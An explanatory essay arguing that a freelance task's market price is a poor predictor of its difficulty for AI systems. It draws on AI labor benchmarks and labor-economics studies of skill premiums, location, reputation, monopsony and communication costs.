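# Why the market price of human work and its difficulty for AI come apart

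## What a task's price and its difficulty for AI mean

An online labor market is a platform, such as Upwork, where clients hire remote freelancers by the project or by the hour. Freelancers write software, translate documents, draw logos, keep accounts and do most other work that can be delivered online. Since 2025, several research groups have tested AI systems on these kinds of jobs. Finished jobs make good tests because each comes with a client's brief, a professional's work to compare against, and the price the client paid.

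A $2,000 job looks harder for people than a $50 job, and so presumably harder for machines. Whether that inference holds depends on what the client paid for and on what makes an AI system fail.

### How clients pay

Upwork's *Decide between hourly and fixed-price contract* describes both types of contract. Under an hourly contract, the freelancer logs time through the platform's software, and the client pays a weekly bill at an agreed rate of at least $3 an hour. The client can cap the weekly hours and dispute them. Under a fixed-price contract, freelancers bid for the whole project and the client pays one sum of at least $5. The client deposits the money with the platform in advance, then has 14 days after delivery to approve the work or request changes. The two sides can also split a project into milestones, each with its own deposit. Upwork's *Hourly vs. Fixed-Rate Projects* recommends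 hourly contracts for work whose scope may change.

If an hourly job takes twice as long as expected, the client pays twice as much. A freelancer on a fixed price has to estimate the hours beforehand and isn't paid for any extra, so a sensible bid allows for some overrun.

AI researchers tend to favor fixed-price work. Upwork staff built *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test made from 322 of the platform's jobs, using only fixed-price jobs with a single milestone. They excluded hourly jobs as too ambiguous in scope and outcome. The prices in such a test therefore come from jobs that are more clearly defined than those in the market as a whole.

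### Dollars in AI benchmarks

The best-known example is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including product animations, floor plans and browser games. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI work at least as good. The paper also reports "dollars earned", which credits an agent with the human's price for every project it completes. When Scale AI, which helped build the index, announced the first results, it reported that the human freelancers had earned $143,991 and the best agent, Manus, $1,720. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) attaches an estimated price to each of more than 1,100 synthetic programming tasks modeled on freelance postings, and scores models by the dollar value of the tasks they solve.

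Other papers estimate some or all of their dollar values instead of taking them from prices. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of tasks from 44 occupations, values each task at its estimated completion time multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage, which gives an average of $398 on the 220 public tasks. *AlphaEval* (2026) uses a similar calculation, but multiplies by a further 1.3 for American workers' benefits and uses hours that a language model estimates and experts then correct. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), about a fifth of the 100 office tasks had real price signals, and three experts estimated prices for the rest. A figure built from wages measures hours, scaled by the occupation's pay, and perhaps nobody has ever paid that amount for the task. Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages probably understate what their experts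 would cost.

Dollars are still a reasonable unit for totaling how much paid work AI could take over, even if a task's price is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. A $5,000 project represents more paid work than a $50 one, whatever makes either of them hard, and a total that ignored the difference would be a poor guide.

### Four quantities that get confused

Suppose a shop owner pays a freelancer $200 to repair the checkout page of an online store. The $200 is the task price, which is what a client pays a human for one finished piece of work. It differs from the freelancer's hourly rate, say $15, because it also reflects how long the work takes. Tasks with very different hourly rates can therefore have similar prices. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects in the Remote Labor Index took 29 hours on average and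 cost about $600, and that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more.

The value of the result to the client is a third quantity. If the broken page costs the shop $1,000 in lost sales, the repair is worth $1,000 to the owner, who would be glad to get it for $200. A price shows only that the client expected the work to be worth at least that much. Yi and colleagues write the expected net value of a way of getting a job done as

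E = sV − c,

where s is the chance of success, V the value of a successful result and c the cost. Take an AI system that would fix the page with probability 0.4 for $5, and a freelancer who would fix it with probability 0.95 for $200 (all four numbers are invented). At V = $1,000 the freelancer is the better choice, with an expected net value of $750 against $395. At V = $250 the AI system is better, with $95 against $37.50. The AI system's chance of success is the same in both cases. Yet when Yi and colleagues estimate the value an agent has captured, they use the historical payout for V, which puts the price back in the place of the value.

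The last of the four is AI difficulty, the chance that a given AI system, with given tools and a given budget, fails to deliver acceptable work on a task. In the example it is 0.6. Unlike the price on the invoice, a task's AI difficulty depends on the system, tools and budget used.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, make this precise. They treat success as a probability that belongs to a pair, one task and one AI. In their statistical model the log-odds that AI system j solves task i are

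log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ − βθᵢ,

with αⱼ the ability of the system, θᵢ a difficulty score for the task and β a positive constant. A better system has a higher α and fails less often on everything, while θ puts the tasks in one order for all systems. Real systems do not agree so neatly on the order, and the authors add a term for variation that ability and difficulty together leave unexplained.

Tools can matter as much as the model. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-5 automated 1.7% of their projects with a command line and 0.8% with a setup for operating a graphical desktop. That is roughly four successes against two on 240 projects, so the comparison is weak evidence. Zhou and colleagues found a much wider gap when they tested Kimi K2.6 on their office tasks. It scored 14.41 out of 100 when it could write code and 0.78 when it could only operate the graphical interface.

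Whether an AI completes a task also depends on how much time and money it is given. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, 21% of the solutions arrived in the third hour of work and would have failed under a two-hour limit. They cost about eight times as much as those from the first hour ($708 against $90). The original Remote Labor Index runs used less than $30 of model fees per project, and sessions in the desktop setup had a default limit of one hour. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the index's other developer, describes runs of up to 24 hours with a budget of $50, or $150 for the most expensive model. The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, but the models had also improved, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the larger budget.

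Under this definition, a task's difficulty also depends on what counts as "acceptable". In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated AI responses to thousands of text-based job tasks. About 60% were good enough to use without edits, 49.7% matched an average worker's output and 27% were better than that. The failure rate for the same responses therefore ranges from about 40% to 73%, depending on which of the three standards is used.

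### The price as a sum

A task price can be written as an accounting sum:

P = w(h + m) + r + f

Here w is the freelancer's hourly rate, h is the hours spent making the deliverable, and m is the hours spent on communication overhead (briefing, questions, revisions and coordination). The risk charge r is what the client pays to reduce the expected loss from work that arrives late, wrong or never, and f is the platform's fee. The rate w includes any skill premium, which is the extra pay a skill earns because few available workers have it relative to demand.

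Suppose the freelancer charges $15 an hour for the checkout page, for 8 hours of making and 3 hours of communication, which comes to $165. A $15 risk charge raises the price to $180, and a $20 platform fee raises it to $200. The fee is 10% of what the client pays, which is realistic because Upwork takes between 0% and 15% of a freelancer's earnings on a contract. Upwork's worked examples show freelancers raising their rates so that the client covers the fee.

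If someone who charges $60 an hour does the same 11 hours of work, the time alone costs $660, before any risk charge or fee. The page still has the same fault and needs the same repair, so for the same AI system with the same tools and budget, the task is exactly as hard as it was at $200.

The other terms work the same way. If the shop owner is indecisive and needs seven more hours of calls, the $15-an-hour freelancer has to ask for about $317, assuming the fee stays at 10%. An AI system that starts from the final written instructions doesn't need those calls. Most benchmark tasks start from such instructions, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that inherently requires dealing with the client and checked that every brief was complete. The recorded prices may well still include pay for the time the original freelancers spent arriving at a complete brief.

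The sum does not explain how a price is set, and freelancers rarely itemize a bid this way. A newcomer may bid low to collect good reviews, and a client in a hurry may overpay. In both cases, w is the rate that makes the sum balance. Researchers usually have P and a rough count of hours. The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 and the median time was 11.5 hours, which suggests an effective rate of around $17 an hour, though the two medians may come from different projects.

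No term in the sum refers to AI, though a market can be designed so that price rises with AI difficulty. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated market in which AI agents trade tasks, sets the reward for a task at five times a reference model's cost per attempt, divided by that model's success rate. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time, the task pays $1. If it succeeds a quarter of the time, the task pays $2. When a client on Upwork hires a person, price can be linked to AI difficulty only indirectly, through the person's skill and time.

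### The argument for using price anyway

The whole case for using price as a proxy for AI difficulty is indirect and rests on two premises. The first is that a task's price tracks the human skill and time it needs. The second is that human skill and time track difficulty for AI. Together, they suggest that more expensive tasks should be harder for AI.

Premise one has considerable support. In the $200 example, the freelancer's time makes up $165 of the price. Freelancers can choose among jobs, so a client who offers far too little for the hours involved should find few takers, and workers with scarce skills can charge more, by an amount that varies with the skill. Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of 0.785 between the logarithm of a project's price and the logarithm of the hours it took, so hours account for about 62% of the variation in log price. However, the freelancers reported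 both numbers themselves, and some gave a fair price for redoing the work instead of the amount a client had paid. If they calculated that price from the hours they remembered, the calculation itself would produce part of the correlation.

The usual argument for premise two is that a long task has more steps, and each is a chance to go wrong. An AI system that gets 99% of steps right, and cannot recover from a mistake, finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. Tasks that require more skill may also be harder for AI, if tasks that take people years to learn call for knowledge that an AI system is less likely to have picked up.

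The research organization METR built a widely used measure on this idea in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's 228 software tasks, human time is a good signal of AI difficulty overall but nearly useless between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely changes with human time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) cautions that some spatial puzzles take a person moments and defeat AI systems, while other tasks would take a person an extremely long time and an AI system very little.

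Both premises can hold and still leave the conclusion weak. Let a be the correlation between price and human time, and b the correlation between human time and AI difficulty. The correlation between price and AI difficulty can then lie anywhere within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a = 0.785, as in the Remote Labor Index, and b = 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the correlation between price and AI difficulty could be anywhere from about −0.02 to 0.97. If the rest of the price (scarce skills, long conversations, protection against failure) is unrelated to AI difficulty, the correlation is the product of a and b, 0.47. It is lower if the rest of the price tends to be high where AI does well. With this value of a, the correlation is guaranteed to be positive only if b exceeds 0.62.

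### Two meanings of "predict"

The claim that price predicts AI difficulty can mean two things. It can mean that among tasks of the same kind, such as spreadsheet jobs, AI fails more often on the expensive ones. It can also mean that AI fails more often on more expensive kinds of work, so that if animation costs more than spreadsheets, AI fails more often on animation.

Four hypothetical jobs show how much the claims differ. Two are spreadsheet jobs priced at $200 and $400, on which an AI system succeeds 80% and 60% of the time. The other two are short music transcriptions priced at $50 and $100, with success rates of 20% and 10%. Within each kind, the more expensive job is harder for the AI system, but across all four, the system fails most often on the two cheapest.

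Premise two is more plausible within one kind of work, where a longer job is often more of the same thing. Across kinds, hours may be a poor guide to difficulty, because transcribing music and cleaning data require such different abilities. The Center for AI Safety found no drop in success on longer projects across the mixed work in its index. Premise one also applies differently across kinds, because hourly rates vary more between a translator and a structural engineer than between two translators. A buyer choosing which of ten similar jobs to give an AI system only needs the link between price and difficulty to hold within one kind of work, but anyone who uses average prices or wages to judge which occupations AI will reach last assumes that it holds across kinds.

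## How online labor markets price skill

Any link between a task's price and the human skill it needs comes from the freelancer's hourly rate. Difficult skills can raise that rate because fewer people learn them. But the rate also depends on how many clients want the skill, what else the freelancer can do, where the freelancer lives, earlier clients' reviews, and whether the client or the freelancer sets the pay.

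### Scarce skills and difficult skills

Suppose 100 clients a week each want a short advertisement read aloud in an American accent, but only 60 freelancers on the platform can do it, each with time for one job. Clients raise their offers until 40 of them give up. If another 100 Americans then join the platform, the rate falls because the skill premium shrinks, even though the scripts are no easier to read. Difficulty adds to the premium only by keeping people from acquiring the skill, and other obstacles do that just as well.

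In *The global polarisation of remote work* (2022), Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues analyzed 1.8 million jobs from one large platform between 2013 and 2020. Announcers, who record audio such as online advertisements, were among the better-paid freelancers. The researchers attributed this to the American accent, which millions of Americans have naturally but most of the world's freelancers find hard to copy. Paralegals and legal assistants earned the most. Their work requires knowledge of the legal system in the client's country, often the United States, but not an exceptional amount of formal education.

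The study also matched a sample of 345,000 projects to 46 official occupations and compared average pay. Occupations that rely on computer skills paid about $16 to $17 an hour, those that rely on language and writing $15 to $16, and clerical work and work based on oral communication only $6 to $9. Pay was higher in occupations that require more education, especially outside technology. This supports premise one, since education is a rough measure of how long a skill takes to learn. Pay was also lower where each project drew more applicants, which has more to do with how crowded an occupation is.

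Work that many people compete to do can still be hard to do well. Pallais's *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2013) describes a 2010 experiment on oDesk (now Upwork) in which data-entry workers who asked for $3 an hour or less were hired to copy census records into a spreadsheet. Of the workers who returned the file, 30% had entered more than a third of the cells incorrectly.

### Skills in combination

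Stephany and Teutloff (2023), in *What is the Price of a Skill?*, estimated premiums for 962 separate skills. They used 49,884 hourly projects that freelancers in the United States completed between 2014 and 2022, so differences in pay between countries play no part. For each skill they fitted the equation

log(hourly pay) = β₀ + β₁ × year + β₂ × occupation + β₃ × experience + β₄ × skill,

where "skill" is 1 if the project required the skill and 0 if it did not. The coefficient β₄ is the premium. It is roughly the percentage by which the project paid more than others from the same year and broad occupation, done by freelancers with similar experience.

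The average premium was 8%. Machine learning earned 40%, while C++, a programming language with a reputation for being hard to master, earned 7%. Premiums also moved over time. Python and Java, two other programming languages, had about the same premium in 2015–2018. By 2019–2022 Python's had risen and Java's had fallen, in line with changes in the number of projects relative to the number of workers. Java programs had presumably not become easier to write. (Demand has shifted again since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.)

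Stephany and Teutloff then tried to explain why premiums differ between skills. As expected, premiums were lower for skills that more workers offered and higher for skills that more projects required. If the paper uses natural logarithms, a skill offered by 1% more workers tends to have a premium about 0.27 percentage points lower. (Stephany and Teutloff write 27 points, but they misread the coefficient.) The numbers of workers and projects alone explained only 5% of the variation in premiums, which seems to count against the idea that premiums measure scarcity.

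The explained share rose to 46% when the researchers added the broad field a skill belongs to and three measures of complementarity, meaning how well a skill combines with others. These are the number of other skills that projects require alongside it, how evenly it is spread among them, and the premiums of the three skills most closely linked to it. This may be because clients often pay for a scarce combination of common skills. Many people can write Python and many understand tax law, but far fewer can do both. In the same data, software skills were worth about seven times as much to freelancers whose other skills were mostly in marketing as to those who mostly did software, and ten times as much to those in finance and law, though a tax specialist's script may be no more complex than a programmer's.

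Stephany and Teutloff call these results associations, because nobody assigned skills to freelancers at random, and people who learn to program outside their own field may be unusually able. The model leaves 54% of the variation unexplained. It doesn't measure how complex the work is, so complexity could account for some of that variation.

The researchers also compared the premiums with an existing score for how closely the occupations that use each skill relate to what AI can do. Better-paid skills were, if anything, slightly more exposed to AI, but the correlation was weak. The score does not separate work AI could take over from work it could only help with, so the comparison provides little evidence of how hard each skill is for AI.

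### Where the freelancer lives

Location produces some of the largest differences in pay. In Braesemann and colleagues' data, freelancers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia charged more than $30 an hour on average, while those in Bangladesh and the Philippines charged about $6. Within countries, freelancers in capital regions earned more than those elsewhere, by 24% in a group of the OECD countries and six large emerging economies, and by 53% in the Global South.

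Part of the fivefold gap in pay between countries arises because freelancers in different countries do different jobs. Braesemann and colleagues found that hourly pay varied even more between occupations than between countries. Training probably explains another part. Average pay was higher in countries with more education and better internet connections, and local price levels made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for both. Their model accounted for 44% of the variation in pay between countries.

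Freelancers also compare an online job with what they could earn locally. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, surveyed 113 freelancers from 39 countries in 2023. Of those whose countries do not use the dollar, 82% said the exchange rate affected their bids. A freelancer who pays rent in rupees can accept fewer dollars when each dollar buys more rupees. A central bank's decision can therefore lower the price of a job without any change in the job or the freelancer.

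### Reviews and agencies

Pallais's experiment is the best evidence of how much a reputation is worth to a newcomer. Of the 3,767 data-entry workers who applied, she hired 952 at random for up to ten hours each. Those who did the work received a public rating from one to five, based on their performance. Half of the people she hired received at most a bland, polite comment with their rating. The other half could receive a comment detailing their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they were rated at least four.

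Among workers with no previous jobs on the platform, 30% of those in the bland-comment group found other work over the next two months, against 12% of those she had not hired. Their average earnings were $27, against $10, and they raised the hourly rates on their profiles by about 10%. For experienced workers, one more bland review made no detectable difference, but those in the detailed-comment group posted rates about 15% higher than the bland-comment group did.

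The newcomers' later success seems to have come from the reviews rather than from anything they learned on the job. Pallais gave them no training, and they worked only 7.6 hours on average. While the job was under way, other clients could see that she had hired these workers but could not yet see a rating, and the workers were no more likely than the control group to find other jobs. They became more likely to do so in the week after the ratings appeared. Across the platform, employment then rose and average pay fell in the job categories that the experiment affected most, relative to other categories, as one would expect from a larger supply of proven workers.

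Newcomers can also benefit from other freelancers' reputations. On oDesk, established freelancers formed agencies, small groups that vouched for new members in return for a share of their earnings. Stanton and Thomas's *Landing The First Job* (2014) uses oDesk data from August 2008 to December 2009, covering 1,126 agencies. New freelancers who belonged to an agency earned 20% more per hour at first than similar newcomers who did not. Freelancers who joined an agency after they had started applying for jobs raised their bids as soon as its name appeared on their profiles. Good feedback later increased independent freelancers' pay by 10% but agency members' pay by only 3%, which narrowed the gap.

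Few newcomers charge less to make up for their lack of a reputation, according to *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025). The freelancers surveyed were unsure of their own abilities and believed that employers take a low rate as a sign of low quality.

Reviews reassure clients who worry about failure, but they also carry information about ability. A veteran's rate is therefore probably a better guide to skill than a newcomer's rate. Two equally able people can charge different amounts for the same work because clients have evidence about only one of them.

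### When the client names the pay

Freelancers on Upwork propose their own rates. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for very short tasks such as labeling a picture, the client posts a fixed reward that workers can accept or decline. An employer has monopsony power when it can pay less than a competitive market would require without losing many workers. Economists measure this power by the elasticity of labor supply, ε, which is the percentage change in the number of willing workers when pay changes by 1%. In a competitive market ε is very large, because a small pay cut drives nearly all workers away.

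*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) estimated the elasticity of labor supply, ε, in two ways. The researchers analyzed about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 to see how much faster workers took up the better-paid ones, after allowing for differences between tasks. They also reanalyzed five experiments that had varied pay at random. In one, the experimenters offered workers 3, 4 or 5 cents to judge whether an Amazon review was positive or negative, with 600 workers at each price. At 3 cents, 357 accepted, and at 5 cents, 371 did, so raising pay by two-thirds brought in only 4% more workers. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1.

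A short calculation shows what this implies for pay. An employer who gains v from each completed task and pays w earns (v − w) × L(w), where L(w) is the number of workers who accept. The most profitable pay is

w = v × ε / (1 + ε).

With ε = 5, workers receive 83% of the value of their work, but with ε = 0.1 they receive only 9%. Dube and colleagues, whose model also includes workers' willingness to continue with more tasks, put the share below 20%. These figures assume that clients exploit their power fully, which many may not. Even so, a change from 3 to 5 cents makes so little difference to who accepts a task that its price is a very poor measure of how hard it is.

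Freelancers on online platforms can charge well above their costs, even though applicants far outnumber jobs. In Stanton and Thomas's data on 170,556 hourly jobs on one platform from January 2008 to June 2010, about 16,600 people applied for work in an average month and only 1,100 got any. Freelancers' rates were still on average 28% above their costs, including what they could have earned elsewhere, mainly because clients see freelancers as imperfect substitutes and the average client considers only 18 applicants. Competition does lower bids somewhat, since the same freelancer bids 3.6% less as the sixtieth applicant than as one of the first ten. Freelancers in a 2023 survey reported markups of 23% to 38%, so high markups seem to have lasted.

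Monopsony is therefore a serious problem for anyone who uses the price of crowdwork to estimate its difficulty. It matters much less for AI benchmarks built from freelance projects, because freelancers have some power to set their prices.

### One logo brief at three prices

A bakery wants a logo, and the job takes eight hours of drawing and two of discussion. At the average rates for their countries, a freelancer in the Philippines would charge $60 and one in the United States $300, before any risk charge or platform fee. These averages cover all kinds of work, so actual rates for logos will differ. The Filipino freelancer then receives a first good review from another client and raises the rate by 10%, bringing the price to $66. The brief and the hours are the same in all three cases. As with the checkout page, the job is equally difficult for AI at every price, provided the work has to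 meet the same standard.

Price could still be linked to measured difficulty if the American draws a better logo. In benchmarks that use the professional's work as the standard, such as the Remote Labor Index, a better logo makes the task harder to pass. Such a link is plausible in the comparison between countries, because a fivefold gap in pay may include a difference in ability. There is almost no case for it in the comparison before and after the review, because the same person is drawing the same logo, and Pallais's results suggest that a review raises pay without the worker having learned anything.

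A task's price can change while the skill and time it requires stay the same. Premise one is therefore false as a strict rule, though it might still be a good approximation if most price differences come from hours, ability and difficulty.

### How much of the price reflects ability and difficulty

Within one skill and one country, higher pay often buys better workers and more difficult work. Location hardly matters in such comparisons, and the other effects are fairly small: about 10% for early good reviews, 20% for an agency's backing and less than 4% for a late place in the queue. If one American illustrator charges three times as much as another, these effects are too small to explain the gap. Greater ability, longer experience or more demanding commissions probably explain much of it.

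Clients act as if quality matters. When they hire, they choose from the cheapest tenth of applicants only slightly more than a tenth of the time. Stanton and Thomas combined the characteristics on freelancers' profiles into an index and estimated that a one-standard-deviation improvement in it affects demand as much as a 38% change in pay.

Freelancers also charge more for some jobs than for others. In the 2023 survey, 96% said the skills a job required were somewhat or very important when they decided what to bid. The adjustment seems modest, though. When a freelancer made several bids in the same week and job category in 2008–2010, the highest was typically about 20% above the lowest, and some of that difference came from competition rather than difficulty. Average bids varied far more from job to job, with a standard deviation of $6.54 around a mean of $11.43. Much of that variation must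 come from differences in applicants and type of work.

These are all hourly rates. For project prices in the Remote Labor Index, hours alone account for about 62% of the variation in log price. That figure already includes some of the effect of difficulty, because harder work often takes longer. The remaining 38% includes the effects of ability and any extra pay for difficulty, along with location, the kind of work, reputation, communication and risk. None of these studies separates those effects, but a freelancer's own bids typically differ by only about 20%, while average pay differs severalfold between countries and occupations. A reasonable guess is that ability and difficulty within a single skill and country account for less than half of the remainder, or under a fifth of all the variation in price across a mixed, international set of projects. Among freelancers with one skill in one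 country, they could easily account for most of the variation in hourly rates.

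## What communication adds to the price

In the bakery example, two of the ten hours were spent discussing the logo, which cost $60 at the American's rate of $30 an hour. How much of this communication a job needs depends on the client as well as the work.

### From job post to approval

A client starts by posting a job. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) found that first-time employers on a large online labor market spent about eight minutes writing the post. Freelancers reply with a bid and a short proposal. The client screens the proposals, may message some of the applicants, and hires one or nobody. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) analyzed about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 on Freelancer.com, a platform similar to Upwork. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the average job drew 29 proposals, and a freelancer took about a minute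 and a half to read the post and apply, so the applicants for one job spent around 43 minutes in total. After the release, the average rose to 63 proposals.

Freelancers ask questions, show drafts, make changes and hand over the files. Hulikal Muralidhar, Rintel and Suri (2022) interviewed 21 experienced Upwork freelancers for *Collaboration, Invisible Work, and the Costs of Macrotask Freelancing*. The freelancers saw a finished job as something they had achieved together with the client. They expect the client to stay involved because they work outside the client's organization and need the client's approval, but clients tend to see managing a freelancer as a burden.

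The price never includes the client's time. Freelancers write proposals and answer interview questions for free. Once hired, they can bill for questions and revisions under an hourly contract, but a fixed price covers only the hours they foresaw. Suppose the freelancer repairing the checkout page agrees to a fixed $200, receives $180 after the platform's fee, and plans to work 11 hours, which comes to about $16 an hour. If the client then asks for seven more hours of calls, the freelancer earns $10 an hour, and the recorded price is still $200. Under an hourly contract at $15, the client would pay another $105 plus the fee.

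In interviews with Hulikal Muralidhar and colleagues, freelancers said they chose between hourly and per-task pay partly to limit unpaid work. If they prefer hourly contracts for vague jobs, the fixed-price jobs that AI researchers favor probably involve less discussion than average.

Online freelancers average eight unpaid hours a week, or 28% of their working time, according to *The hidden costs of gig work* (Rani, 2024), a presentation by an economist at the International Labour Organization. Counting these hours lowers average earnings from $16 to $12.60 an hour in developed countries and from $7.60 to $5.40 in developing countries. Communication takes up only part of this time, which also includes searching for jobs, administration and studying for tasks. Rani argues that self-employed people traditionally build unpaid work into their prices, but that competition on platforms makes this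 difficult. Freelancers may still recover some of the unpaid time through their rates, which Stanton and Thomas found were well above their costs.

### What poor communication costs

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment on teamwork between freelancers, *Team Production in International Labor Markets* (Lyons, 2016). Lyons hired 324 programmers from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh on oDesk in 2013 and paired each PHP programmer with a JavaScript programmer. Each pair had to add three features to an existing program, one in each language and one that needed both. Lyons randomly varied whether the two came from the same country and whether they worked together in a shared online workspace with a chat function. All the programmers could communicate in English, and none charged more than $4 an hour.

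Working together raised output by 30% when the programmers came from the same country and lowered it by 33% when they did not. Productivity rose by more than 50% in same-country teams and fell by 75% in mixed teams. Mixed teams did worst when their members' skills did not overlap, which made them depend more on each other. Lyons found signs that they had trouble communicating, but no evidence that people disliked working with foreigners or expected to do badly with them. She paid by the hour, so the same feature cost more when productivity was lower. An AI system that can write both languages does not need a partner, so it avoids this communication problem. However, the study covers one small programming task without a manager, and it measures communication between freelancers, not with a client.

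Clients seem to expect communication problems too. Hong and Pavlou (2017), in *On Buyer Selection of Service Providers in Online Outsourcing Platforms*, studied 11,541 software projects and found that clients were less likely to choose freelancers who differed from them in language, time zone or culture. A good reputation reduced the disadvantage from language and culture but not from time zones, perhaps because a freelancer whose reviews show good communication still works different hours from the client.

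On Nubelo, a Spanish-language platform where most jobs required repeated exchanges with the client, freelancers from developing countries were at a greater disadvantage on complex tasks. JustJobs Network's *Are Online Work Platforms Creating a Frictionless Global Labor Market?* (2016) attributes this to the time and effort clients expected communication to take. Clients may also have had more doubts about foreign freelancers' ability to do complex work, which would produce the same pattern.

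Difficult communication can lower a price as well as raise it. Suppose a client values her time at $50 an hour and expects to spend two more hours explaining a job to a freelancer abroad than to an equally good local one. She will hire the freelancer abroad only if that bid is at least $100 lower. The job's price is then low because the job needs a lot of communication, most of which takes up the client's own time.

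Clients also used to pay for signs that a freelancer understood the job. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each proposal was tailored to the post, including whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the goal. Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when the average winning bid was $113. Freelancers who wrote more tailored proposals were also more likely to complete the job. Both relationships weakened or disappeared once language models could write the proposals. Galdin and Silbert treat tailoring mainly as a sign of general ability, so only part of the $26 can reflect easier communication.

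Clients and freelancers can explain less when they work together again. The freelancers Hulikal Muralidhar and colleagues interviewed tried to get repeat work because it saved them the search for new clients and taught them how a client's business worked, though the researchers did not measure the time saved. A freelancer who has worked for a client before can work from a two-line message that would be useless to a new freelancer or to an AI system with no record of the earlier jobs.

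### What benchmark designers leave out

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues started from Upwork's 64 categories of work. They excluded work that depends on dealing with the client, such as tutoring, work that requires a team, such as project management, and work that involves testing or using a client's live systems. For the remaining categories, freelancers supplied the brief and input files after finishing the job, when they already knew what the client wanted. The researchers asked the freelancers for clarifications and missing material, then instructed the AI agents, "Do not ask any questions."

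In one of the published projects, the agent has to design six furniture layouts for an apartment, choose one as final and draw detailed plans for it. Ordinarily the client would choose. In some other projects, the researchers removed from the brief some features that the professional had delivered, and told evaluators to ignore them. The dollar values still come from the original jobs, except where freelancers estimated a fair price for redoing the work. Those estimates may leave out the cost of the original conversations, since nobody would need to repeat them.

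Yi and colleagues were stricter still. They had expert freelancers check that the post and attachments for each of UpBench's fixed-price, single-milestone jobs contained everything needed to do the work. A post failed if it required substantial follow-up questions or access to the client's accounts, or if it had broken links or missing documents. The experts did not see the messages between the client and the original freelancer, but the jobs' dollar values still cover whatever discussion took place.

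The dollar label in both benchmarks therefore includes payment for work that the AI system was never asked to do. Neither paper measures how large that part is. Communication surely makes up a larger share of the price for some jobs than for others, so removing it could change both the order of the jobs by price and the percentage of total value that AI completes. If the share were the same for every job, neither would change. For example, two jobs might each take a freelancer 20 hours at $15 an hour, one with 18 hours of production and two of discussion, and the other with eight hours of production and 12 of discussion. Both would carry a $300 label, but the AI system would be doing $270 worth of the freelancer's work in the first job and $120 worth in the second.

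Brand and Burnham think complete, self-contained briefs are more realistic for freelance projects than for office work, because freelancers have less context to deal with. They also point out that people often go back and forth to work out goals, specify requirements and give feedback, while the Remote Labor Index and GDPval give an AI system one static prompt and grade the result.

### Vague requests and long meetings

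Some jobs need a lot of communication because the client can't say what they want. If a freelancer expects a café owner to ask for a "warm but modern" logo and then reject five drafts, the price will include the extra hours. An AI system would have the same trouble with the request, so in this case the reason for the high price also makes the job hard for AI.

Better writing doesn't supply details the employer left out. In Wiles and Horton's 2023 experiment with 181,962 new employers, the platform offered a random group a first draft of their job post written by a language model. One employer requested a spreadsheet showing how often a search term appeared in a list of business media. The draft asked for someone with "attention to detail" and "time management skills" but didn't give the search term or name the publications, because the employer hadn't. Employers offered drafts spent 40% less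 time writing, and their posts were 18% less likely to lead to a hire.

In a later version of the study, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) describe the posts as more generic and less informative. They estimate that the losses per post, mainly from jobseekers' wasted time, were six times what employers saved. Vague writing explains only part of the fall in hiring, because some of it came from less serious employers who would not otherwise have posted a job.

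Other jobs need a lot of communication for reasons that have little to do with the deliverable. A client may want a weekly progress call, or live nine time zones away, so that each question takes a day to answer. Like the indecisive shop owner's calls, these raise the price without making the job harder for AI.

When researchers turn a client's vague request into a complete brief for a benchmark, the vagueness no longer makes the job hard for AI, though it may still have raised the price. Jobs with high communication costs will therefore tend to look easy for their price, whatever the reason for those costs. In the market, where the request is still vague, price and AI difficulty could be more closely linked than in a benchmark.

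### One round of feedback

Removing conversation with the client from a task also removes helpful feedback. The human deliverable in the Remote Labor Index is usually one that a client paid for, perhaps after several rounds of changes, and the AI system has to match it without any client comments.

Yi and colleagues tested how much comments help. Expert freelancers graded each AI submission against a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria and wrote feedback on each one. A job counted as complete only if the submission met every criterion marked critical or important. When a submission failed, the agent could receive the feedback and try again. These were the results in 2025:

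| Model | Jobs completed at first attempt | Jobs completed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no control group in which the AI simply tried again without feedback. If GPT-5 had the same 19.6% chance of success on every job, a second attempt without feedback would complete 19.6% of the jobs it had failed, slightly more than it completed with feedback. But the jobs a model fails are harder for it than average, so a retry without feedback would probably succeed less often than that. Feedback may well have helped, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

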